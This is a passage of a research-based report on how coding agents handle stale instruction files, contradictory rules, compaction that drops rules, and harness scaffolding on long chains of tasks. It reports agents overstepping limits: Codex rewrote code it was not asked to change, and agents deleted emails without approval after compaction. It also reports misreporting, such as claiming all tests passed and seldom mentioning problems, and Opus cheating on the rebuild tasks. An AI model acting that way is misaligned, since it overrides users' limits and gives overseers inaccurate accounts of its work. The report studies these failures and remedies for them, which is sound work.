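| Skill leakage | Includes instructions for rare tasks that would fit better in a skill | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting instructions | Contains rules that contradict each other | 28 | 16 |
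| Init fossilization | Has only one commit, so nobody has revised it | 24 | Not applicable |
| Blind reference | Points to a document without saying what it is for | 16 | 14 |

Of the 100 files, 91 had at least one smell, but that figure includes minor waste as well as real faults. Repeating a linter's rules uses some tokens but may do no other harm, and a file of 200 lines isn't necessarily worse than one of 199.

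Contradictions are the most serious item on the list and the hardest to detect, since 12 of the 28 cases the model flagged were false positives. That leaves 16 files in 100, though the true number could be higher because the researcher checked only the flagged cases. In one confirmed case, the instruction file for the inkline project lists `packages/ui/components` as the location for components, then gives `packages/components` as the place to create new ones.

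Of the files with a conflict, 81% were also in the "context bloat" group, partly because longer files contain more pairs of lines that could contradict each other. A file with n lines has n(n − 1)/2 such pairs, so doubling its length from 200 to 400 lines roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 19,900 to 79,800.

None of this shows how much damage the faults do. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that for skills in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*. They inspected 575 skills and confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies, such as documentation that promises a function the skill's script doesn't have. About two thirds of the skills had at least one. The researchers then built 49 tasks, each designed to expose an agent to one of these faults, and gave agents the original skill, a version with only that fault repaired, or no skill.

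| Model | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.4% | 74.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 49.8% | 70.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.9% | 87.0% | 89.3% |

The percentages are the average share of a task's checks that the agent's work passed. The faulty skills still helped all three models a great deal, so removing them would have been a mistake. Nearly every agent read the faulty skill, but the fault ended up in Haiku's finished work in 30% of runs and in DeepSeek's in only 12%. These tasks led agents straight to the faults, so the losses in ordinary work are probably smaller. A count of contradictions is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will fail.

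### When the file no longer matches the code

An instruction can also conflict with the code, usually because the code has changed and nobody has updated the instruction file. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) used an existing documentation checker to look for such conflicts in 356 repositories. The checker took names of functions, files and other parts of the code from instruction files, kept those that existed when the instruction file was first committed, and searched for them in the current code. Only 230 of the 18,048 names were missing, but they were spread over 82 repositories (23.0%).

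Treude and Baltes treat this figure as a rough indication. When one of them inspected 50 of the names the checker had flagged as outdated, only 32 clearly were. But the checker also missed any names that developers had added to the file later, and it can't detect outdated conventions.

Even well-maintained projects have outdated instructions. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes a skill file at the database company Supabase that told agents for 13 days to avoid React 19 patterns, although the company's dashboard had already moved to React 19. In Codex's own repository, an AGENTS.md file told agents for 24 days to update a document that no longer existed.

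*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to show what agents do when written instructions conflict with existing code. The researchers put a style guide with ten rules in a project whose working code broke either four or all ten of them. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the guide on every disputed point. They did so even when the guide prescribed the worse practice and the code showed the better one. For example, agents used floating-point numbers to divide amounts of money, which can introduce rounding errors, although the existing code used whole cents.

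In another experiment, with ten trials per condition, Mohammadi and colleagues counted how often agents chose the better of two practices. The agents did so in 100% of decisions with a correct guide, 33% with no guide, and 0% with an outdated guide. The researchers conclude that a team should delete an outdated convention file rather than leave it in place. The results are also strong evidence for keeping a correct one, because agents without it usually failed to pick up the better practice from the code. However, the tasks included an instruction to reread the guide, so it is less surprising that the agents followed it so completely.

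### Forty projects with an outdated file

Xu and Wu tested ordinary instruction files, which agents receive without any reminder. They built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests and a request for a new feature. The request never mentioned conventions, but adding the feature required four or five choices between a convention the instruction file prescribed and a conflicting one that all the existing code used. For example, the file might prescribe `print` for reporting messages when every module used `logging`, Python's standard tool for recording them. Each convention was prescribed by the file in some projects and used by the code in others, so a model's own preferences couldn't explain the results.

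Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each worked on every project twice without any further instruction and twice with one extra sentence, for a total of 320 runs. The extra sentence, placed in the user's personal instruction file, was an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" whenever documentation and code disagree, and to list the inconsistencies in the final reply.

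| | Claude Code | Claude Code with the sentence | Codex | Codex with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

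Without the sentence, 90.1% of choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code almost always noticed the problem but usually obeyed the file anyway. In one reply it listed four modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", so it assumed the code was wrong. The only exceptions were conventions for money and configuration, where it followed the file less than half the time.

Following a written rule while pointing out that the code does something else is fairly reasonable, and many employers would want a new colleague to do the same. The developer at least learns about the conflict. Codex behaved worse. It reported a conflict in only two runs, and in 20 runs it changed existing code that it hadn't been asked to touch. In those 20 runs it removed a median of 198 lines from nine files, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. In one case, Codex replaced a defined list of column types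 with plain text constants, as the written instructions prescribed, and the tests could no longer import the list. Tests written for an old convention may also fail after a careful, deliberate change to a new one, so some of these failures may not be programming errors. But a developer who asked for a small feature would still have to review or undo a large change.

### Why did the agents follow the file?

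Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how each source reaches the model. The instruction file arrives in a user message and the code as tool output, which ranks lower in the instruction hierarchy. An outdated description of the code can therefore outrank the code itself.

If this explanation is right, agents should follow the file even after they notice the conflict, and a sentence that gives the code precedence should reverse the outcome, because that sentence also arrives as an instruction. Both predictions held. Claude Code introduces the file with a warning that its contents "OVERRIDE any default behavior", but the warning cannot explain the result, because Codex adds no such warning and followed the file even more often.

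The sentence clearly works on these projects, but its success doesn't establish the cause. An agent could reasonably prefer the file's rules to the existing code, which shows only what people have done, not what they should do. Style guides often describe conventions a project is moving toward, and nothing in the task told the agent which source was newer. An agent that reasoned this way would follow the file by default and the code once told to, whichever kind of message contained the rule.

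The experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues also casts doubt on the idea that the type of message is the whole cause. Their style guide was an ordinary project file that the agents had to open, so it presumably reached the model as tool output, just like the code. The agents still followed the guide over the code every time. The request to reread the guide may have given it extra authority. The researchers leave open whether authority, the form of the text or the reading order was responsible.

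Laddha and colleagues tested open models on tasks that involved choosing a tool or a place to write a file. The models followed a policy at the start of the conversation less often when it was in the system message than when the same text was in a user message. The difference was 6 to 49 percentage points, and the hierarchy predicts the opposite. Position may matter too. Both Claude Code and Codex place the user's personal file before the project's file in the same message, so the added sentence was in the position that usually took precedence in the open models.

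A better test would keep the wording the same and change only the type of message or the order. It would also test the two halves of the added sentence separately, since an agent that has to list inconsistencies may pay more attention to the code even without a rule on which source to follow.

### When the added sentence could do harm

The remedy for a bad instruction here is to add another instruction. Runs with the added sentence took slightly less time and fewer tool calls. But the sentence applies to every project the developer works on, and Xu and Wu tested it only on projects where the file was out of date.

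Instructing an agent to follow existing code when it conflicts with the instruction file can backfire, because sometimes the code is what's out of date. Suppose a team decides to replace `print` with `logging` and updates its instruction file first. The agent would then keep writing `print`, adding to the code the team has to change. The same instruction could also override some rules that teams write after a mistake. If a rounding error leads a team to require whole cents in new code, while older modules still use floating-point numbers, the agent would follow the practice that caused the error.

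Real projects are often less consistent than these test projects, where all the existing code agreed. An agent told to follow "the existing code" in a half-finished migration may find examples of both conventions and copy whichever file it opened first. For many teams, it may be worth asking the agent to report inconsistencies without telling it which source takes precedence. Nobody has tested that version, but it would let a person decide which source is right.

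### Outdated commands and paths

A wrong convention usually produces code that runs, so the agent gets no sign of the error, but an instruction with a wrong path or command tends to fail when the agent follows it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three such instructions from active open-source projects. In 732 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, the study had Claude Code fix 22 small bugs with the instruction left outdated, corrected or deleted. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

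| Type of instruction | Left outdated | Corrected | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a source file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version they had. No task required the source file whose listed location was wrong, so no agent looked for it there. An outdated line may therefore have no effect for months, then cause trouble on the first task that depends on it.

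The outdated test command named a folder that no longer existed, so no tests ran. The agents usually shortened the command's output by passing it through a second program, and because that program succeeded, the harness recorded the whole command as a success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests, and the agent had to notice this from the output text. All 40 runs ended with a correct fix, but a less careful agent could easily report that the tests had passed.

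With the outdated command, Sonnet made 7.8 tool calls per task, compared with 5.8 when the command was correct. This difference came from an exploratory analysis and isn't significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Sonnet also made 7.8 calls without any command, because it had to work out how to run the tests. Deleting the line therefore saved no calls compared with leaving it outdated. Mohammadi and colleagues found that deleting a wrong style guide was much better than leaving it in place, so the right response depends on what the line does. In both experiments, correcting the line is best if somebody knows the correct version.

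No agent corrected the instruction file in any of the 732 runs. That wasn't part of the task, and many developers would object to an agent editing its own rules without permission. But the final reply mentioned the problem in only 21 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path. The next session then starts with the same wrong line. In Xu and Wu's experiment, by contrast, both agents reported conflicts every time they were given the added sentence requesting it.

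### What vendors advise

Anthropic warns that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily". It recommends reviewing all instruction files periodically to remove outdated or conflicting lines, and suggests having Claude search for them. Rules for only one part of a project can go into separate files that load when the agent works there, so they don't conflict with rules for other parts. According to Xu and Wu, the documentation covers conflicts between two instruction files but not between a file and the code.

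Periodic review is sensible but easy to neglect. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which developers had never changed 73.8% of the configuration files after the first commit. In the sample collected by dos Santos and colleagues, the figure was 24%, though the code in all of those projects had changed since. Asking a model to find contradictions helps, but a person still has to check the results, because 12 of the 28 flagged cases were false alarms.

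Treude and Baltes point out that a simple text search can run automatically with every code change and flag names in the instruction file that no longer exist in the code. This would probably have caught the outdated reference to the test folder on the day the folder moved. It wouldn't catch an outdated convention, but many conventions can go into a linter instead of the instruction file. If the code breaks a linter rule, the next check fails and somebody has to decide whether to change the code or the rule.

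## What happens to instructions as a session gets longer?

An agent can break a rule late in a session even when the rule matches the code and contradicts nothing. Sometimes the harness still sends the rule at every step, but the model follows it less often. In other cases, compaction has replaced the message containing the rule with a summary that omits it. Either way, the developer sees the agent break a rule it followed earlier, but the remedies differ because a rule lost in compaction has to be sent again before the model can follow it.

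### Rules that are still in the context

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions to test common advice about how to lay out instruction files. The agent had to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit. McMillan varied the file's length, the rule's position in it, the number of instruction files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule by forbidding comments inside functions. A program checked 16,050 functions for the comment. Without an instruction file, no agent added it.

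None of the four features had a detectable effect on compliance. With Sonnet 4.6 and 50 sessions per condition, compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file, 65.2% with 100 lines, 67.7% with 250 and 64.0% with 500. Compliance was 63.7% without the contradicting file and 64.1% with it. A Bayesian analysis favoured "no effect" by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for the contradiction.

The evidence on a rule's position in the file is weaker. Compliance was 5.9 points lower with the rule at the bottom than at the top, and the margin of error was about the same size, so the true loss could be as large as 12 points. McMillan's conclusion that the data rule out effects above about 6 points therefore seems too strong.

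The rule was also trivial, since adding a fixed comment takes no judgement and leaving it out breaks nothing. The contradiction was mild too, because a general style preference conflicted with a specific rule that had a stated purpose. A long or contradictory file could still do harm when the rules are harder to apply, such as "update the documentation whenever an interface changes".

Compliance fell as the agent wrote more code. Each additional function was associated with 5.6% lower odds of compliance (odds ratio 0.944, 95% interval 0.937 to 0.951). If compliance started at 70%, it would be about 57% ten functions later. McMillan hadn't set out to test this pattern and noticed it during analysis, but it also appeared with Opus 4.6 and in a second project.

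The average doesn't reflect the large differences between tasks. For component files, which contain reusable parts of a web page, the table shows compliance by the order in which the agent wrote the functions.

| Task | Functions 1–3 | Functions 4–15 | Functions 16–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build an analytics dashboard | 98% | 66% | 14% |
| Refactor a sidebar | 66% | 35% | 24% |
| Add a login system | 90% | 55% | 84% |

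Compliance stayed high throughout in the files for whole pages and layouts. The narrow interval around 5.6% therefore describes an average over three very different tasks and is a poor guide to a fourth. The agents began applying the rule unreliably early on, rather than gradually dropping it. About two thirds of sessions had at least one omission, and in those sessions the first typically came at the fourth function. Afterwards the agents still added the comment 55% of the time.

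### Prohibitions and accumulating requirements

Whether a rule requires or forbids something may also matter. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had models investigate a scripted server fault after reading a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five forbade something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the model had to write a long incident report. Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included the incident number every time.

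Gamage argues that prohibitions in general decay while requirements persist, and that security rules are at risk because most of them are prohibitions. The data support a narrower claim. Only four of the 12 models have separate results for each rule, and one of those, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost none. In the other three, most violations of prohibitions were of the ban on bullet points. The bans on headings, the first person and the word "however" held in at least 87% of reports at every depth. Models also broke some requirements. Qwen 3.5 often left out a compulsory closing phrase from the start of the session.

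The difference could also arise because a compulsory phrase appears in the model's earlier replies, which then serve as examples to copy, while a bullet point that the model left out provides no example. Gamage's experiment can't separate this effect from a loss of attention to the policy file.

Extra tool definitions made the problem worse for some models. When Gamage added 20 of them, about 10,000 tokens, the share of reports that Qwen wrote without bullet points at turn 5 fell from 60% to 10%. The added definitions made little difference to Mistral at later turns. A developer who installs several MCP servers may add a similar number of tokens.

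Requirements can also pile up within a single task. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Dente et al., 2026) started from a fixed description of a web service and added rules about how the code should be structured. Performance fell by an average of 30 points across 80 tasks and seven models. A task with more requirements has more ways to fail, so this doesn't show that agents lose track of rules over time. But it's relevant to a team that keeps adding rules, because the whole set may be hard to satisfy even if each rule is easy to follow alone.

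### Rules that compaction removes

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) quotes Codex's warning to users that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate". Benchmarks are unlikely to reveal that a rule was lost in compaction, because pass rates depend mostly on the code, which is still on disk.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still follow a rule after the harness compacts the session history. Each of nine scenarios, mostly office and operations work, begins with a rule such as never emailing anyone outside the company. Harmless work follows, the harness compacts the history, and the user then asks for something that would break the rule. Software checks the agent's tool call, such as the recipient's address in an email. To isolate the effect of compaction, Chen also ran each request with the full history and with no rule at all.

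Across seven models, agents never broke the rule when they had the full history. They broke it in 30% of runs after compaction and in 47% of runs when nobody had stated it. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

A separate model then judged whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 runs where the summary omitted it. These counts include some runs with planted text meant to influence the summary. An agent whose summary omits the rule therefore behaves roughly as if it had never received the rule.

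Chen also checked that the length of the conversation wasn't the cause. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when given an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when given a summary that omitted it, and in none when the rule was restored to the same summary. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. Three different agents broke the rule in 7% to 13% of runs with GLM's summaries and in 33% to 93% with DeepSeek's.

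Rules specific to one organisation are most at risk. Compaction raised violations of these rules by 50 points, compared with 6 points for norms that models already follow from training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Most of a team's own coding rules are organisation-specific.

Every scenario ends with a request to break the rule, so the 30% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary work. Chen also kept the summaries very short. With a budget of 300 words, 88% of rules survived and agents broke them in 7% of runs. With 15 words, 23% survived and the violation rate was 28%. However, repeated compaction raised the violation rate from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

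*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similar rates when no one asked the agent to break the rule. An agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b was told to suggest emails to delete, but to delete none until the user approved. It deleted none before compaction. Afterward, the user only prompted it to continue, and it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary kept the rule in 25 sessions, and the agent broke it in two of those, compared with 28 of the other 75.

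Wang and colleagues also collected 126 rules from real bug reports and feature requests that coding agents had worked on. No summarising method kept more than 28.6% of them, though most of the methods used small or open models.

The evidence closest to everyday programming is more reassuring. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real sessions between developers and coding agents. Users had stated 269 requirements and rules before a compaction, and the next summary kept 81% of them. It dropped only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could change. An agent can often work out what it is building from the files, but a limit like "leave this folder alone" may exist only in the conversation.

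Asking for the rules to be kept doesn't reliably preserve them. In the same study, agents also had to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but an average of 0.9 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.9 after the tenth and 2.7 after the thirtieth. Each summary draws on the previous one, so a rule that is dropped stays lost. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7.

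Salle and colleagues couldn't show that these losses led to more mistakes. In the real sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped rules that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%), a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.28). They broke none of the six dropped rules that limited what they could change. When Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on the rebuilding tasks, it nearly always started before the first compaction. Losing a rule does harm only if the agent later has a reason to break it, which seems uncommon in ordinary coding.

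### A rule given at step 3 and gone at step 80

In an invented session, a developer asks an agent to add phone numbers to an online shop's customer records. The project has a migrations folder, which holds scripts that change the structure of the database. The live database lists the scripts it has already run so that none runs twice. At step 3, after the agent has looked through the project, the developer types "do not touch the migrations folder", because a colleague will write the new script.

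From step 4 to step 79, every request to the model contains that message. At step 40, a test fails because the test database has no column for phone numbers. The quickest fix is to add the column to an existing script, but the model follows the rule. It notes that the column is still missing and goes on to the order form. Even with the message present, the model might have broken the rule, as agents did in McMillan's sessions, and a reminder might then have helped.

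At step 80 the history reaches the harness's limit. The harness prompts the model for a summary, which correctly lists the goal, the files the agent has changed, the failing test and the remaining work. It omits the folder because the agent has done nothing there. The harness then discards the older messages, including the one from step 3.

At step 81 the model receives the system prompt, the instruction file and the summary. It reads in the summary that a test fails because a column is missing, so it opens the newest migration script and adds the column. The test suite builds a fresh database from the scripts, so the test passes and the agent reports success. But that script has already run on the live database and doesn't run again, so the column is never added there, and the shop fails as soon as a customer enters a phone number.

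The tests can't reveal this mistake. A reviewer might spot the changed script in the list of files, and anyone who compares the requests at steps 79 and 81 can see that the rule has disappeared.

### Gemini CLI's fixed summary format

A summary's format can also determine what gets lost. Gemini CLI has a `save_memory` tool that stores a user's lasting preferences. When the history gets too long, a separate prompt makes the model fill in a fixed form, which then serves as the agent's only memory of the session. Mason, whose analysis of system prompts is described in the previous section, reports that this form had no field for saved preferences. The tool and the form each worked as intended, but nobody had specified how a preference should pass from the tool to the form.

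In January 2026, Google merged a patch for the compaction system after a report that it could enter an endless loop. The patch reordered the steps and cut the text to fit a token budget, but it didn't add a field for preferences. Mason treats Google's bug report as independent confirmation of the flaw, but it is weak evidence because an endless loop is a different fault.

Mason also says preferences are guaranteed to be lost, but inspected only the prompt and code and didn't run a session. The harness might reload the stored preferences another way. Some versions of the form also have a field for the user's constraints and preferences, so a preference could survive if the model copied it there.

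*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, reports that only Gemini CLI checks its own summaries. *Context Compaction Showdown* (2026) describes the check as a second call in which the model looks for omissions. This could restore some lost rules, but the model may not look for anything the form doesn't cover.

### Repeating, preserving or enforcing a rule

A hook can repeat a rule every few steps or immediately after compaction. This could help both when the model is neglecting the rule and when the summary has left it out. Gamage proposes regular reminders, and McMillan recommends, but didn't test, hooks that repeat the rule. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, restating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13. One likely reason some remained is that a summary can also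 distort the task. In one session, the summary turned "suggest emails to delete" into "delete emails". A hook also can't repeat a sentence from the chat unless somebody has copied it into the hook.

Keeping rules outside the summary has worked better in tests. Chen's version stores them separately and inserts them word for word after every compaction, which adds about 47 tokens each time. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models. Agents also completed 99% of permitted actions, so the reminder didn't make them too cautious. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and add any rule to a list, which captured 90% to 95% of the rules. In a test with two possible answers, the share of compliant answers rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

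The simplest place to keep a rule is the project's instruction file. *Inside the Scaffold* reports that Codex restores its initial context after compaction. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a benchmark of coding sessions with several requests, found that compliance with rules in repository files declined much less over successive turns than compliance with rules in the user's messages. But a rule for one task doesn't belong in a permanent file. If the developer in the invented session had put the ban on migrations there, the colleague's agent would have refused to write the new script. An automatic list has the same problem unless something removes the rules that no longer apply.

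Enforcement in software doesn't depend on the model's context. A hook that rejects any change to the migrations folder works just as well at step 81 as at step 4, provided it also covers changes made through the command line. A linter could find every missing `// @tracked` comment, however many functions the agent had written. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* cites a related result from CodeSpec, a system in which a model turned structural rules into automatic checks. On complex tasks, the pass rate was 71.8% with the checks and 43.8% with the rules as text.

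Many instructions about how to work, such as "discuss the design with me first", are hard to check automatically, and summaries drop them about as often as they drop bans. Preserving the text of these instructions is the better option. Where a block is possible, its error message should give the rule and the reason for it, because after step 80 the model may not be able to find them anywhere else.

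## Does added scaffolding help on long tasks?

A developer can avoid compaction by splitting a large job into separate requests and starting a new session for each. The agent then builds on code it has no memory of writing, and earlier unnoticed mistakes remain. Harness makers offer remedies such as progress notes, planning agents and reviewing agents. The evidence on whether a larger harness helps is mixed. In a large benchmark of such work, agents did no better in three other harnesses than in a very simple one. However, Anthropic published a case study in which a plain agent built a broken program and a team of three agents built a working one.

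### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models on long series of requests. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request corresponds to a change the project's developers made. The agent sees only a description of the change, which language models wrote from the developers' tests.

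The agent begins each request in a new conversation, with the code as it stood after the previous request. When it submits its work, a separate program runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. The agent never sees the test results, and it receives the next request even if its work failed.

Every model ran in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, and attempted each chain of requests eight times. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the hidden tests. On average, the models completed 51% of chains. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 67%, and Claude Opus 4.8 did worst with 39%. The models completed 66% to 84% of the individual requests in the chains.

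The completion rate for individual requests understates the agents' performance. A request counts as complete only if tests already failing from earlier requests now pass too, so one unrepaired mistake can make every later request count as incomplete. Agents made new mistakes in 4,787 of 55,545 requests, or 8.6%. When they started from the developers' own code, they completed 93% to 97% of requests.

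A model reran 1,733 doubtful cases and attributed 795 of them, about a sixth of all failures, to the benchmark's hidden tests being stricter than the description or contradicting it, so the true completion rate is probably somewhat above 51%. The projects were also small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start of a project's first chain.

### How small failure rates add up

Even a low failure rate adds up over 20 requests. If an agent fails each request independently with probability h, its chance of completing all 20 without a failure is (1 − h)²⁰. At a failure rate of 3%, 54% of 20-request chains would have no failures, and at 6%, only 29% would.

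Between 3% and 6% of chains that had not yet failed did so at the next request, depending on the model. The formula predicts that 57% of chains will have no failure for Opus 5.5 and 29% for Opus 4.8, and the actual shares were 56% on the first attempt and 27.5%, respectively. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate wasn't constant, rising from 3.3% over the first five requests to 6.7% over the last five. To keep 90% of chains free of failure, an agent would need a failure rate of about 0.5% per request.

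Averaged over the ten models, just under 40% of chains had no failure at any point. Completion was higher, at 51%, because later work sometimes repaired earlier failures, but only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again.

An unrepaired mistake also makes the next request harder. Cuadron and Gupta measured this by having three models attempt the same requests on code containing a mistake the agent had missed and on the developers' own code.

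| Model | Next request failed, after a missed mistake | Same request failed, on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two are too large for that. Messy code doesn't seem to be the explanation, because when the agents' earlier work had passed its tests, they did only about one point worse on their own code than on the developers'.

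The most common first failure in a chain was breaking something that had worked, usually a feature from an earlier request. In one chain, a request changed a text format so that it no longer used a colon. Two requests later, Fable 5 ran the project's visible tests and found two that still expected the colon. It put the colon back without being asked and reported that all tests passed. This change made the hidden tests for two earlier requests fail. The old tests had the same effect as the outdated instruction files in earlier sections, because the agent followed them instead of the newer code.

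A real team would normally have updated those tests along with the format, so the benchmark is harsher than ordinary work in this respect. Cuadron and Gupta checked how much this matters by letting the agent see the tests for earlier requests. The share of next requests that GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 completed then rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. Part of the gain may have come from names and conventions that the tests revealed. The experiment tested single requests starting from correct code, not whole chains, but a 4-point change in the failure rate could make a large difference over 20 requests.

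### The same chains in other harnesses

To see whether a different harness would help, Cuadron and Gupta ran four of the models in the command-line version of Codex, the OpenHands development kit, and Pi. Each combination of model and harness got one attempt at each of 58 chains, and the harness started fresh for each request. The table shows how many chains each combination completed.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Codex | OpenHands | Pi |
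|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 | 31 | 34 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | 28 | 32 | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 30 | 27 | 28 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32 | 15 | 22 | 24 |

No other harness raised completion above mini-SWE-agent's for any model. The differences range from zero to a loss of 29 points. In five of the twelve comparisons, the 95% interval is entirely below zero: GLM-5.3-Flash in all three other harnesses, Opus 5.5 in Codex, and GPT-5.6 in Pi. The other seven intervals include zero, and the highest upper bound is a gain of 10 points, for GPT-5.6 in OpenHands.

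These losses are weaker evidence against large harnesses than they seem. Pi is a minimal harness, so its poor results can't be due to too much scaffolding. Four of its chains failed because a command hung for more than two hours, and Pi has no time limit on individual commands, so these failures support adding a guardrail.

The baseline scores may also have been high by chance. In mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.6 completed 55% of these 58 chains, compared with 46% of all 280 on its first attempt, and Kimi K3 completed 52%, compared with 45%. Either these chains were easier than average for both models, or the baseline runs went unusually well.

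In mini-SWE-agent, Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 together completed 68 chains without a failure at any point, compared with 68 in Codex, 71 in OpenHands and 58 in Pi. With these models, Codex and OpenHands were therefore about as good as mini-SWE-agent at avoiding mistakes. They completed fewer chains overall because agents in mini-SWE-agent more often repaired a mistake during later requests. Cuadron and Gupta don't explain why, and with so few chains, chance could account for much of the difference in repairs.

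GLM-5.3-Flash is the clearest case of a harness making things worse. It broke a working test in 26% of chains in mini-SWE-agent, 36% in Pi, 47% in OpenHands and 62% in Codex. The other three models did not show this pattern, and Cuadron and Gupta attribute the pattern to the model rather than the harnesses. In Liu and Han's comparison on single tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash did about as well in Claude Code as in mini-SWE-agent. Single-task tests may therefore miss a weakness that matters over a long project, though the two studies share only one harness.

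Before this comparison, Cuadron and Gupta ran GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 through each chain in one long conversation. They found no significant difference between harnesses, but the experiment could rule out only effects larger than about 21 points.

### An outside check

Telling the agents that they had made a mistake helped more than changing the harness. Cuadron and Gupta repeated the main experiment, but whenever one of the first 19 requests left any of the chain's hidden tests failing, they gave the agent one extra session to repair the code before the next request. In the prompt for that session, they repeated the description of the failed request and told the agent that external verification had failed, but not what was wrong.

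| Model | Chains completed, no check | Chains completed, with check | Chains with a broken test, no check | Chains with a broken test, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7% | 69.6% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8% | 63.9% | 42.1% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 44.6% | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
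| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 67.1% | 31.1% | 34.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.4% | 52.5% | 44.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.9% | 52.9% | 37.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% | 47.9% |
| Average | 50.6% | 59.4% | 35.4% | 40.8% |

Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain is statistically significant for seven of the models, and the three exceptions are all from OpenAI. In a separate experiment, a fresh session without the message did not help, so the improvement came from the information in the message, not from having another try.

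With every model, adding the check increased the number of chains in which at least one request broke a working test, whether or not the agent later repaired it. Cuadron and Gupta blame the missing memory, since the agent has to work out again how the code works before it can fix it. The check also raised the median number of model calls per chain from 217 to 234 for Opus 5.5 and from 739 to 902 for GLM-5.3-Flash.

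Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its failures in one round when the message named the failing tests, compared with 16.8% when the message indicated only that something had failed. Four rounds of the vague message raised the repair rate to only 28.8%. But the specific message also led the model to break a working test more often, in 12.0% of repair rounds instead of 7.2%.

These results are close to the best such a message could achieve, because the hidden tests determined when it was sent. Ordinary checks sometimes raise false alarms. Opus 5.5 completed 69 of 100 chains with no check and 76 with an accurate one. When the check also rejected half of the model's correct submissions at random, the model completed 67, so the benefit was gone.

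The agents' own tests were a poor guide to whether a submission would fail. Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing test run failed 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% overall. An agent that has misunderstood a request will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its tests.

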